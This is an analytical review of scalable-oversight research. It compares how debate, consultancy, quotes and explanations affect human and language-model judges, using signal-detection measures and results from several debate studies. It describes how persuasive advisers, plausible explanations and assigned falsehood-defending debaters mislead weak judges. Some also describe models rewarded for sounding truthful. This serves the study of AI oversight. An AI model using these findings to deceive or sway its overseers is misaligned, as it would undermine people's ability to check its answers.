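# Do output formats that help human judges also help language-model judges?

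## Why model judges stand in for people, and what "carrying over" means

Scalable oversight is the part of AI safety research that studies how to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) applies the term wherever a model may be better than people at most of what a task requires. Much of the experimental work compares output formats, which are the ways a model can present an answer and its support, such as a debate or a set of quotations. Researchers show the output to a judge, who decides whether the answer is right, and count how often the judge decides correctly. The judge is a person in some experiments and a language model in many others, and a format that helps one kind of judge may not help the other.

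### Weak judges and their stand-ins

People can supervise some tasks because they can do them, and others because they can recognise success, as with a robot's backflip. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a harder class of tasks, where a person cannot tell whether an answer is right by looking at it. Its example is a move in the board game Go by AlphaZero, a program so much stronger than any human player that nobody can assess the move just by looking at it.

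This matters during training because developers train language models partly on human ratings of their answers, a method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) argues that if the raters cannot tell true answers from false ones, this method teaches a model to sound truthful. This also matters after training, when the overseer is often one person deciding whether to accept one model's answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) starts from this situation. In both cases the person is a weak judge, meaning one with less information or ability than the model that produced the answer.

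The most direct experiment would use people as judges, but that is slow and expensive, so researchers substitute a model that is weaker than the one whose answers it judges. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) call their model judges "stand-ins for human judges" in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), each session in the human study took about 11 minutes. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) analysed 507 decisions by people and more than 75,000 by models. At 11 minutes each, 75,000 decisions would take one person almost seven years of full-time work.

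Models have stood in for human judges since debate was first proposed. Irving and colleagues used an image classifier as the judge in their only formal experiment. Two programs argued over which handwritten digit an image showed, revealing six pixels between them, and the classifier's accuracy rose from 59.4% with random pixels to 88.9%. For real debates, they proposed training a model to predict the human verdict and checking it by showing the same debate to the model and a person.

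Developers also use model judges to score answers during training, and no person looks at most of the scores. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studies debate mainly for this purpose. Here the inference goes from people to models instead of from models to people. A developer who reads that debate helps people wants to know whether it will also help the model that assigns rewards. Carro and colleagues give a reason to doubt it, since debate raised accuracy among their human judges but had mixed effects on their model judges.

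### The formats

In a debate, two models argue for opposing answers and the judge picks one. Irving and colleagues base the idea on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If so, a judge who could not find the flaw in an argument may still recognise it once an opponent points it out. Irving and colleagues let the debaters choose what to argue for, whereas most later experimenters assign one debater the right answer and the other a wrong one.

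In consultancy, a single model argues for an assigned answer, which is correct half the time, and the judge decides whether to believe it. Michael and colleagues designed it as a worst case of training on human ratings, where the judge cannot trust the expert and no opponent is there to expose it. Consultancy is an easy baseline for other formats to beat. Elasky and colleagues object that forcing a model to defend an answer it would not endorse can make consultancy artificially weak, so they let their consultant defend its own answer.

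A verified quote is a passage that software has confirmed appears word for word in the source. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a system that could produce only exact quotes from the documents it retrieved. People then judged whether each quote supported the answer. The software cannot confirm that a quote is representative, and GopherCite sometimes picked misleading evidence from reputable sources.

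An explanation is a model's argument for its own answer, either reasoning it writes before answering or a justification it adds afterwards. It doesn't come with an outside check, as a quote does, or a reply from an opponent, as a debater's argument does.

A critique describes possible faults in a finished answer. It may come from a second model or from the one that wrote the answer. Elasky and colleagues cite work by Saunders and colleagues and by McAleese and colleagues in which critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code, though the critiques sometimes described problems that didn't exist.

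### How experimenters make a judge weak

No experimenter has a superhuman model and a ground truth to check it against, so experimenters have to create the gap between judge and model artificially. The most common way is to hide a text from the judge. Irving and colleagues proposed replacing "thinks better" with "knows more" by letting the debaters see something that the judge does not. Michael and colleagues asked questions about science-fiction stories that only the debaters could read, and let them reveal at most about 1.8% of an average story per round. The handicap worked, since judges began 91% of the debates nearly undecided, with a probability between 45% and 55%.

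Limiting the judge's time is a milder version of hiding the story. Bowman and colleagues gave people five minutes with a story that takes 15 to 30 minutes to read. Michael and colleagues combined the two by hiding the story and lowering the judge's score for every extra round.

A judge can also lack knowledge. To create this gap, Bowman and colleagues used specialised exam questions, and Carro and colleagues chose ten scientific and technological developments that few members of the public have heard of. Finally, a judge can have all the information and still reason less well than the debater. In one pairing tested by Elasky and colleagues, the debating model solved 62.5% of a set of abstract puzzles on its own and the judging model solved 12.5%, though both could see each puzzle in full.

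What a result means depends on whether the judge lacks the text or reasons less well. If the text is hidden, a format can help just by showing the judge the decisive passage. If the gap is in reasoning, the format has to help the judge check something already visible. Hidden-text results will probably also carry over to people more easily, because hiding a story deprives a person and a model of the same thing. But a person and a small language model that both reason less well than a large one probably make different mistakes.

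### Same direction, same ranking, same size

The basic measure of a format is its gain:

gain = accuracy with the format − the same judge's accuracy with a stated baseline

Studies use different baselines, so the baseline needs to be stated. The naive baseline is the judge's accuracy with no help from the stronger model. Other studies compare against consultancy or against the judge's own answer before the debate begins, which Carro and colleagues and Rahman and colleagues both record. A gain over consultancy may not be a gain over the naive baseline if the consultant misled the judge often enough.

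A gain carries over when it holds for the other kind of judge, which can refer to its direction, the ranking of the formats, or its size. Suppose people score 60% unaided, 75% with debate and 70% with verified quotes, while a model judge scores 50%, 56% and 62%. The direction carries over because both formats help both judges. The ranking doesn't carry over, because people do better with debate and the model does better with quotes. The size doesn't carry over either, since debate adds 15 points for people and 6 for the model.

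Which sense matters depends on the decision. Someone deciding whether to pay for a human trial needs only the direction to carry over. A team that tests ten formats on a model and plans to give the best one to people needs the ranking to carry over, and with the numbers above, it would choose the wrong format. Anyone who wants to state how often human overseers will err needs the size of the effect to carry over, which is by far the most demanding of the three. The ranking can also carry over when the direction doesn't, because a format that helps people and harms models can still rank first with both if it harms models less than the other formats do.

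Size has a further complication, which is that judges start from different places and have different amounts of room to improve. A common correction is the performance gap recovered, which Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, took from work on training strong models with weak ones:

performance gap recovered = (accuracy with the format − naive accuracy) / (accuracy with full access − naive accuracy)

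A judge with full access can read the hidden text. If full access would bring a judge to 90%, a ten-point gain recovers a quarter of the gap for a judge who starts at 50% and two thirds of it for one who starts at 75%. The fraction recovered is 0 when the format has no effect, 1 when it helps as much as the text itself, and negative when it does harm. It becomes erratic when the gap is small. It has no obvious meaning when nothing was hidden, so it suits hidden-text experiments and few others.

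### Discriminability and criterion

Accuracy is also a flawed measure, because it changes both when a judge gets better at telling right answers from wrong ones and when the judge merely becomes more trusting or more suspicious. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, separates these two changes.

The theory assumes that each answer leaves the judge with an impression of how likely it is to be right. Impressions of right answers form one bell curve and impressions of wrong answers another, lower down the scale and overlapping the first. The judge draws a line somewhere and accepts everything above it. Discriminability, written d′, is the distance between the two peaks in standard deviations. The criterion, written c, is the position of the line relative to the midpoint between the peaks, and a lower value means readier acceptance. Both follow from two observable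 rates. Let H be the share of right answers that the judge accepts and F the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

where z is the standard normal quantile, the function that turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve: z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) about −1. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) applies the same two formulas to language models deciding when to act.

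An invented example shows why the separation is useful. A judge shown only the answers accepts 80% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones. When explanations are added, the same judge accepts 90% of the right ones and 47% of the wrong ones.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (H) | 80% | 90% |
| Wrong answers accepted (F) | 30% | 47% |
| Discriminability (d′) | 1.37 | 1.36 |
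| Criterion (c) | −0.16 | −0.60 |
| Accuracy, half the answers right | 75% | 71.5% |
| Wrong answers rejected | 70% | 53% |

d′ has barely changed, so the explanations have not made the judge better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They have made it more likely to accept an answer, whether right or wrong. Accuracy falls by only 3.5 points because the extra right answers it accepts offset most of the extra wrong ones, but the judge now catches barely half of the errors. The effect on accuracy also depends on the share of answers that are right. If 90% were right, the same change in behaviour would raise accuracy from 79% to 86.3%, and a researcher who looked only at accuracy would report that explanations help.

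Something close to this happens in real data. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, showed 14 models answers to questions about images, with and without explanations. Average accuracy fell by less than two points while rejection of wrong answers fell by 12.5 to 13.8 points. The criterion can also move the other way. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, found that longer accounts of the checks a model claimed to have made pushed some model judges towards rejection. (They treat rejection as the positive response, so in their paper a lower c means readier rejection, the reverse of the convention above.)

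Elasky and colleagues point out that accepting a wrong answer during training is worse than rejecting a right one, because the first reinforces flawed reasoning while the second only withholds a reward. A shifted criterion is probably also easier to repair than lost discriminability, because we can ask a judge to be stricter, but asking won't help it detect a difference it misses.

The formulas assume that the two bell curves are equally wide, though *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) gives a version for unequal widths. They also break down when a judge accepts all or none of the answers, so researchers slightly adjust rates of 0% or 100% before using them. Finally, the formulas are designed for a judge who accepts or rejects one answer at a time. A debate judge who must pick one of two answers cannot be too trusting in general, but can still favor, for example, whichever answer comes first.

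### Which experiments can answer the question

Five kinds of study bear on carrying over. They are in rough order of how much weight they deserve.

1. Both kinds of judge see the same material. If people and models read the same transcripts on the same questions, and the researchers measure both against the same baseline, a difference in gain must come from the judges or from chance. Chance is a real worry when the human sample is a few hundred decisions. Formats in which the judge asks questions weaken the design, because each judge's questions produce a different transcript.

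2. Developers train a format on one judge and test it on another. Kirchner and colleagues, for example, trained models to write solutions that a small model could check. If people then find such solutions easier to check as well, the training has found something more general than one judge's quirks.

3. Experimenters alter a surface cue on purpose. A surface cue is a feature of the text that does not bear on correctness, such as length, formatting or tone. Holding the answer fixed and changing one feature of the presentation, as Cai and colleagues do with explanations, gives clear evidence of cause. It shows whether a judge is open to a particular influence, and leaves open whether a whole format helps. It addresses carrying over only if someone repeats the change with the other kind of judge.

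4. Only one kind of judge takes part. These studies are often large and careful, but to learn about carrying over one has to set a study of people beside a study of models, and the two will usually differ in their questions, their debaters and their baselines too. Any of these could produce the difference.

5. Records show arguments changing people's minds outside the laboratory. The readers had their own reasons to care about the question, which paid participants may lack. But nobody assigned the arguments at random, and there is often no agreed right answer, so a record of this sort can show that an argument persuaded someone without showing that it should have.

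## Debates judged by both people and models

Three studies tested debate and consultancy with both human and model judges. Khan and colleagues hid a story from the judge, Rahman and colleagues used claims about COVID-19, and Carro and colleagues used little-known developments in science and technology. Debate made people more accurate in all three. It also helped the models that judged the hidden stories, but on questions of public fact it helped some models and harmed others.

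### Stories the judge cannot read

Khan and colleagues took their questions from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts. They used only science-fiction stories, mostly from the 1950s to the 1970s, which few judges would have read. They kept a question only if every reader with unlimited time had answered it correctly and fewer than half of the readers with limited time had. They cut the choices to the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, so a judge who guesses is right half the time.

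Two copies of GPT-4-Turbo, one of the strongest models of late 2023, each argued for one of the two answers over three rounds. They wrote simultaneously, so each saw only the other's arguments from earlier rounds. To make the arguments more convincing, the researchers had the model write 16 drafts of each and kept the one that another copy, without access to the story, rated most persuasive. Debaters could quote the story, and software marked whether each quote was exact. Debaters had 150 words per argument and consultants had 300, so a judge read at most 900 words in either format.

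The human judges were a trained and selected group. The researchers hired 30 people at $35 an hour and trained them for a week on easier questions, showing them the right answer after each. They then tested them for a week on hard questions without answers and kept 21, dropping those who often disagreed with the others or explained their verdicts badly. They avoided selecting on accuracy because someone employing a real overseer wouldn't know the right answers either, but agreement turned out to correlate closely with accuracy. The 21 practised through weeks of pilot experiments before the final test, which had 47 questions and produced 953 judgements.

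The table sets their results beside those of GPT-4-Turbo, the strongest of the model judges. The last four rows follow from the first four.

| | People | GPT-4-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Naive accuracy | 60% | 48% |
| Accuracy with consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Accuracy with debate | 88% | 76% |
| Accuracy with the full story | at least 89% | 92.5% |
| Debate minus naive | 28 points | 28 points |
| Debate minus consultancy | 10 points | 22 points |
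| Gap recovered by debate | 70–97% | 62% |
| Gap recovered by consultancy | 45–62% | 13% |

Compared with no help, debate added 28 points for both people and GPT-4-Turbo. Consultancy, in which a single adviser helps the judge, added 18 points for people but only 6 for the model, so debate's lead over consultancy was 10 points for people and 22 for the model. Reporting only that lead would suggest that debate matters much more for model judges, when the model was just worse at dealing with a single adviser.

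The share of the gap recovered gives a third answer, but it depends on how well people answer these questions with the story in front of them, which nobody measured. Khan and colleagues instead used a figure of 89% from QuALITY's creators, which implies that debate recovers 97% of the gap for people. But that figure covers all the hard questions, including some that careful readers got wrong, and the experiment used only questions that every careful reader got right. If people with the story would score 100%, debate recovers 70% of the gap for them, slightly more than the 62% it recovers for the model.

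Whether debate helps people and the model by similar amounts depends on the scale as well as the baseline. In percentage points of accuracy, its gain over the naive baseline is about the same for both judges, but its gain over consultancy is not. If we instead count the share of errors removed, the pattern is closer to the reverse. Debate removed 70% of people's errors and 54% of the model's relative to the naive baseline, and 45% and 48% relative to consultancy.

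It is probably partly luck that the gains for people and models match so exactly, at 28 points. People can't judge the same question twice without the first attempt influencing the second, so their naive figure comes from a separate set of 24 questions. If these were a few points easier or harder than the 47 in the main test, the two gains would no longer be equal.

The ranking is better supported. Both kinds of judge did best with debate, second best with consultancy and worst with no help. Human accuracy in debates stayed between 86% and 92% across the pilot experiments, which varied the prompts and the debating models, and debate beat consultancy in every experiment that included both. Khan and colleagues also repeated the model-judge part of the study on 400 questions, and each model judge again did better with debate than with consultancy.

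Consultancy helped people much more than it helped model judges, and the mistakes each made suggest why. Khan and colleagues read the transcripts behind all 161 wrong human verdicts and recorded what had gone wrong, sometimes noting several causes for one verdict. In 74% of the failed consultancies, the judge could not get the key evidence out of a consultant who was defending the wrong answer. The judge went along with the consultant without having seen any plausible evidence in only 14%. The model judges, by contrast, tended to accept what they read. They gave quotes that had failed the software's check as much weight as exact ones until the researchers rewrote the models' instructions.

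This makes Elasky and colleagues' objection to assigned consultancy more serious for the model. When the consultant is wrong half the time, a judge who always believes the consultant scores 50%. If the consultant could read the story and defend its own answer, the same judge would score about 92%, well above GPT-4-Turbo's score with debate. The 22-point lead therefore depends heavily on how often the experimenters made the consultant defend a wrong answer.

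### Confidence, questions and extra rounds

An overseer also needs to know which verdicts to trust, how long a debate should run, and whether the judge should ask questions. Human and model judges differed more on these points.

Khan and colleagues found that people judging debates were underconfident, meaning they were right more often than their stated confidence implied. GPT-4-Turbo was overconfident on the same transcripts. The measures differ somewhat, because people typed in their confidence, while the researchers took the model's from the probabilities it assigned to the two answers. The design also pushed people towards caution by capping the confidence they could enter at 95% and having them first spend an hour or two on an exercise that teaches forecasters to match their confidence to their record.

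Human confidence was still useful. The human judges were at least 75% confident in 65% of their verdicts, and 94% of those were right. Debate also beat consultancy at every confidence cut-off for GPT-4-Turbo, so the ranking of the two formats carries over to the model, but the cut-offs wouldn't. The researchers showed the model each debate twice, with the two answers swapped the second time. In about a quarter of the cases where the swap reversed its verdict, the model was more than 98% confident. A team that sends doubtful cases to a second judge would need to set separate thresholds for people and models.

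In one version of the experiment, judges could question the debaters between rounds. This made no difference to human accuracy, which surprised the researchers, since questions let a judge steer the debate towards whatever is still unclear. But model judges became less accurate on the set of 400 when GPT-4-Turbo asked the questions. Someone who had tested only models would reject live questions as harmful, although for people they only add time.

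Longer debates also hurt the weaker models. Khan and colleagues ran debates of up to six rounds, and GPT-3.5-Turbo became clearly less accurate after the second. GPT-4-Turbo held steady, but it also did best after one or two. Khan and colleagues didn't run a matching test with people. Of the 16 human judges who answered a questionnaire, 44% wanted more than three rounds, and none reported usually deciding after the first. This hints that people make better use of a long exchange, though wanting more rounds doesn't show that they judge better with them.

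The order of the answers affected GPT-3.5-Turbo the most. It affected GPT-4-Turbo about as little as it affected people, except that people relied on order more when they had no arguments to read. Experimenters can easily correct for this in models by showing each debate in both orders and averaging the results, but a person can't reread a debate as if it were new.

Training a model judge on human examples could help close the remaining differences. Khan and colleagues tried this with GPT-3.5-Turbo, using 569 examples from the debates between people that Michael and colleagues had collected earlier. Training it to produce only the correct answer raised its accuracy to about that of Claude 2.1, a stronger model, but training it to reproduce the human judges' written reasoning lowered its accuracy. They suggest that copying human reasoning kept the model from learning to deliberate efficiently.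 The result comes from one old and fairly weak model, but it shows that training a model to imitate human judges' reasoning may not make it judge as they do.

Showing GPT-4-Turbo a few solved debates before it judged raised its score by about 6 points. Debates that people had misjudged worked no better as examples than others, although the researchers had expected them to be especially instructive. Using more than four of them made the model's judgments worse.

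Pooling verdicts helped people more than it helped the model. Combining six human verdicts, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy with debate from 88% to between 95% and 98%. Taking the majority of three GPT-4-Turbo verdicts added 4 percentage points, and further votes added nothing. Part of the human advantage comes from the study design. Each person read a freshly generated debate, so pooling also averaged out differences in the quality of the arguments. This matters because in 67% of the debates that people judged wrongly, the debater defending the right answer had chosen quotes poorly. The rest of the advantage is probably real, since different people make different mistakes, whereas one model asked three times tends to repeat its own.

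### Claims people already have opinions about

Rahman and colleagues wanted to know whether debate works when judges already have opinions about the topic, as they wouldn't with an obscure science-fiction story. They surveyed 650 Americans about COVID-19 and chose 68 as judges. Half held mainstream views, and the other half believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks don't work.

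These people judged whether claims about the disease were true or false. The 121 claims came from a collection that experts had checked against journal articles, and included claims about whether pregnant women face a higher risk of severe illness. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant. There were 448 debate sessions and 448 consultancy sessions, each with three rounds, and the judge responded in every round. People answered before and after each session, and their first answer is the baseline.

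Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy. Consultancy did much better with the hidden stories, where it added 18 points.

The choice of baseline matters here too. Measured against people's own first answers, debate raised accuracy by about 7 points for both mainstream and sceptical judges. Rahman and colleagues report a benefit of 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptics because they compare final accuracy after debate with final accuracy after consultancy, which lowered mainstream judges' accuracy by 7.5 points and raised sceptics' by 5. Their figures therefore don't show that debate mainly helps people who already accept the science. The difference between the groups may also be chance, since the test of whether the format mattered more for one group gave p = 0.13.

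The published breakdown of the consultancy sessions is detailed enough to work out how trusting the judges were.

| | All | Mainstream | Sceptical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the consultant when it was right (H) | 84% | 86% | 82% |
| Accepted the consultant when it was wrong (F) | 63% | 71% | 53% |
| Discriminability (d′) | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.83 |
| Criterion (c) | −0.66 | −0.83 | −0.49 |

Human judges, like models, believed a single adviser too easily, accepting almost two thirds of the answers from consultants who were wrong. Mainstream judges accepted answers more readily than sceptics and were worse at telling right consultants from wrong ones. Perhaps people who trust health authorities also tend to trust an articulate adviser with citations.

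The study's design favours debate. The consultancy sessions came first, and the researchers chose only 51 of the 68 participants for the debates, based on their thoughtful engagement and clear reasoning. The debate judges were therefore more practised and probably more careful. Their first answers were hardly better than those in the consultancy sessions, which suggests that they didn't know more about the disease. But they may have made better use of arguments, which could explain some of debate's 10-point lead.

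Rahman and colleagues then gave the same task to models. With debate, GPT-4o scored 69.8% and Qwen2.5-7B, a far smaller model, scored 70.7%, so people and both models were within a point of each other. All three scored higher with debate than with consultancy, Qwen by 19 points and people by 10. Debate's lead over consultancy was also about twice as large for the model as for people with the hidden stories.

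It is less clear whether debate made the models more accurate than they were unaided. Rahman and colleagues write that Qwen "sometimes even improves" on its unaided accuracy when it judges debates, referring to both the COVID-19 claims and a second set about climate, which suggests that it often did not improve. If so, debate's advantage over consultancy holds for both human judges and Qwen, but its advantage over judging unaided may not extend to Qwen.

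### How often a model's verdict matches a person's

Two judges can be equally accurate and still disagree about which claims are true. To check for this, Rahman and colleagues had a model judge each claim that a person had judged. In debate, GPT-4o gave the same verdict as the person 67.9% of the time.

That number needs a yardstick, since two judges who are each right 70% of the time will often agree by accident. They agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their errors were independent, we would expect

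0.701 × 0.698 + 0.299 × 0.302 ≈ 0.58

or agreement in 58% of cases. The observed rate is 10 points higher, so people and the model did share some of their mistakes. Combining the agreement rate with the two accuracies shows how many. GPT-4o was wrong in about 47% of the cases that the person got wrong and in 23% of those that the person got right.

The connection between the human and model judges' verdicts is real but modest, and it doesn't necessarily mean that they reason alike, because some claims are harder for everyone. However, agreement might have been higher on identical transcripts, since each judge asked their own questions and the two debates could diverge after the first round. It would also help to know how often two people agree about the same debate, because we can't expect a model to match a person better than another person does.

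Someone using GPT-4o to predict an individual's verdict would be wrong about one time in three. That error rate may be tolerable for estimating average accuracy, where the mistakes can cancel out, but it makes GPT-4o a weak basis for predicting which false claims will get past a human overseer.

In consultancy, human and model judges agreed 52.2% of the time. People were right 60% of the time, so independent errors would produce agreement between 50% and 54% for any model accuracy from 50% to 70%. The observed rate falls in the middle of that range, so the model's verdict after a consultancy was almost no help in predicting the person's.

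To make GPT-4o judge more like a human, Rahman and colleagues also gave it a real participant's age, education, politics and COVID-19 beliefs and told it to judge as that person. Accuracy with debate rose to 77.3%, and to 78.5% when the debaters also knew the persona and could tailor their arguments to it. The researchers take this as a sign that such judges could help supervise frontier models.

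In debate, though, the persona did not make the model a better imitation of people. Its agreement with the real participants was 66.1%, slightly lower than without the persona. Because the persona judges were more accurate, the agreement expected from independent errors alone rose to about 61%, so the excess over chance shrank from 10 points to 5. The persona brought the model closer to the participants only in consultancy, where agreement rose to 64.7%.

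The persona may not have caused the gain in accuracy, because the instructions changed along with it. The prompt for persona judges also instructed them to count evidence as verified only if it came with a source address, and to challenge claims without a proper citation. The default prompt was vaguer about evidence. Stricter rules might raise accuracy even without a persona.

### Newer models and unfamiliar technologies

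GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o are now several generations old, so neither study shows how well current models judge. In a more recent comparison by Carro and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 debated 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about subjects such as mirror life and supersonic aircraft. The debaters had no secret text to draw on, and the model judges score lower than Opus 4.5 on standard tests. Each human judge read one debate.

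The headline result is that debate raised human accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% in a group of 92 people. That group happened to start well below chance, which left many wrong answers to correct. Two other groups read debates in the same way before a group discussion, and they gained less. Pooling all 324 people gives a smaller but better-supported gain, from 48.5% to 58.6%, with 58 people moving from wrong to right and 25 from right to wrong.

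The models in this table judged without any imposed beliefs.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (three groups pooled) | 48.5% | 58.6% | +10.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | +5.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | +3.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | −0.5 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | −1.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | −6.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | −24.8 |

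Among these models, only the rise in accuracy for GPT-5.2 and the fall for Gemma, the smallest, were statistically significant. Carro and colleagues conclude that we shouldn't assume the benefit to people extends to models. This seems right about the direction of the effect, but its size is less discouraging than the table makes it look. GPT-5.2 got 15% of its answers wrong without debate, and debate removed over a third of those errors, compared with a fifth of people's errors. The models that lost accuracy are a bigger concern, especially Gemma, which picked the right statement nearly three-quarters of the time on its own but did no better than chance after reading both sides.

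Consultancy did not improve accuracy for either kind of judge. Human accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, while average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100. The accuracy of Claude Sonnet 4, the only model that judged consultancies, fell from 84.4% to 76.6%. This was about as large as its drop with debate, so debate did no better than consultancy with that judge.

Pooling votes again helped human judges more than model judges. Carro and colleagues put human judges who had read the same debate into groups of three and weighted their votes by confidence. The groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Panels of three or seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 showed no significant gain, but the comparison isn't quite fair because the researchers had instructed part of each panel to start from a false belief.

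Those instructions were meant to imitate mistaken people, but they produced judges more stubborn than people. People who really held a false belief about the general topic went from 20% to 44% correct after a debate. Models with the same belief written into their instructions mostly stayed wrong: Claude Sonnet 4 went from 13% to 8%, GPT-5.2 from 17% to 6%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 4% to 20%. The prompt asked them to keep to the assigned perspective and also to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that a model that kept its view may just have been following the first instruction. The personas in the COVID-19 study also produced judges unlike the people they imitated, but those judges were more accurate.

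### Why people led in one study and trailed in another

With debate, people beat GPT-4-Turbo by 12 points on hidden stories, tied with the default models on COVID-19 claims, and finished at least 20 points behind every commercial model on new technologies. The change in tasks probably explains more of this shift than improvement in the models between the studies, which date from 2024, 2025 and 2026.

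Neither kind of judge could have learned the answers about the hidden stories in advance, but models were trained on a great deal of text about COVID-19 and supersonic aircraft. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and less when it has to change a belief the judge already holds. Khan and colleagues had seen signs of this in early trials, where debates between copies of GPT-4 did not improve Claude 2's answers to general-knowledge questions. A debate can do little to help a model that would already answer correctly, and it can still persuade the model to switch to a wrong answer.

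The evidence also differed. When a debater quoted one of the stories, software had checked the wording, and 13 of the 16 judges who filled in the questionnaire relied mostly on quotes. In the COVID-19 debates, GPT-4o marked its own evidence as verified without any outside check. Rahman and colleagues had also deliberately collected misinformation for the side defending the falsehood, so a citation didn't show that a claim was true. This difference in evidence probably explains why consultancy was so much more useful with the stories, where even a dishonest consultant had to work with real passages.

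Prior beliefs are a less convincing explanation for the weaker human results on COVID-19. Mainstream and sceptical judges scored within about two points of each other after debate and gained equally from it. Strong opinions of either kind might still make people worse judges, but the study had no group without such opinions for comparison.

The difference in confidence probably comes from how the researchers prepared the judges. In the COVID-19 study, the human judges had no calibration training and could claim complete certainty. They were overconfident, most of all when they claimed more than 80% certainty. The Brier score, which is the average squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome (lower is better), improved from 0.272 to 0.231 with debate and worsened from 0.266 to 0.335 with consultancy. We therefore can't rely on human judges being underconfident in debates unless they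 are trained and selected, but calibration was better with debate than with consultancy in both studies.

Better models are unlikely to explain the tie on COVID-19, because the small Qwen model did as well as GPT-4o. In the story debates, however, stronger model judges were clearly more accurate. Rerunning the hidden-story experiment with current models and a new group of trained people would show whether the 12-point human lead was due only to the weakness of 2023 models.

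## Debate and critique studies with only one kind of judge

Most experiments on debate and critique use only people or only models as judges. The studies also differ in many other ways, and these differences explain most of the apparent pattern that short arguments don't help people while a single critique gives models all the help they need.

### Arguments that added nothing to the quotes

*Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) used a draft of QuALITY, the question set that Khan and colleagues later used for their hidden-story debates. Fourteen freelance writers read the stories and argued either for the right answer to a question or for a tempting wrong one. Each argument was at most 500 characters long and came with one to three excerpts from the story. Writers earned a bonus each time a judge picked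 the answer they had argued for, 50 cents if it was wrong and 10 cents if it was right.

The judges were 194 crowdworkers who had 90 seconds per question. They alternated between seeing the story alone, the story with the excerpts, and the story with both excerpts and arguments. The researchers report accuracy for three sets of questions, which differ in how the wrong answer was chosen. Across these sets, the excerpts raised accuracy by 4 to 10 points, and adding the arguments lowered it by 2 to 5 points.

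Parrish and colleagues used an unusually demanding baseline because they gave it the quotes as well, though later papers cite their result as a failure of debate. Compared with the story alone, quotes and arguments together raised accuracy by 1 to 5 points. Hidden-story experiments usually compare debate with a judge who has seen nothing, so any gain from the quotes is counted as a gain from debate. Kenton and colleagues point to a similar pattern in the data of Khan and colleagues, where quotes alone improved accuracy more than quotes and arguments together.

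The two writers for each question also worked independently, so neither pointed out the other's mistakes. To test whether this was the problem, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, paid other freelancers to write replies. They kept the better half of 32 candidate judges, gave them up to five minutes per judgement and let them abstain. With excerpts alone, these judges were right 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.5%. With excerpts, arguments and replies, they were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7%. The replies made almost no difference, since the same judges had been right 72.8% of the time before reading them. When the researchers increased the penalty for mistakes, judges abstained more and were wrong about 13% of the time, with or without arguments. None of the differences between judging with and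 without arguments was statistically significant.

### Debates between people

Michael and colleagues got a much better result from similar questions by hiding the story and letting judges question the debaters. Their 19 participants, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, served as both debaters and judges. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies (p = 0.04). The study had no separate naive baseline, but judges began close to 50%, so debate probably added more than 30 points to their unaided accuracy. The experiment can't show how much of that gain came from the quotes.

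The comparison with consultancy also has a weakness, because the researchers introduced consultancy only in June 2023, four months into data collection, and the group of debaters changed over time. Judges learned the right answer after every session, so their practice in earlier sessions should, if anything, have favoured consultancy.

The advantage disappeared when GPT-4 replaced the human speakers, with judges right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. GPT-4 supplied less than half as much quoted text per round as people did, and 35% of what it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotes, compared with 3% for people. GPT-4 was also worse at deceiving judges, who rejected the wrong answer in 87% of the consultancies where GPT-4 defended it, but in only 60% of those where a person did.

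A debate's value to people depends on how well the debaters argue. With the more carefully selected model arguments in the study by Khan and colleagues, people scored 88% in debates and 78% in consultancies. The consultancy score is close to the one in the study by Michael and colleagues, so the two studies differ almost entirely in their debate scores. They used different questions and judges, so this comparison is only suggestive, but a study that finds no benefit from debate may just have had weak debaters.

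### When people know the model is usually right

In these experiments, judges know that half of the arguments defend a wrong answer. A real overseer is more likely to believe that the model is usually right, and so to be tempted to defer to it. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) designed the experiments in *Confirmation bias* around this temptation.

In the first, 192 people recruited online each answered four two-option questions about contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an artificial language. Everyone could question GPT-3.5 before deciding. The researchers had chosen the questions so that the model's earlier answers were right on exactly three of each person's four. Half of the participants first read model-written arguments for both answers.

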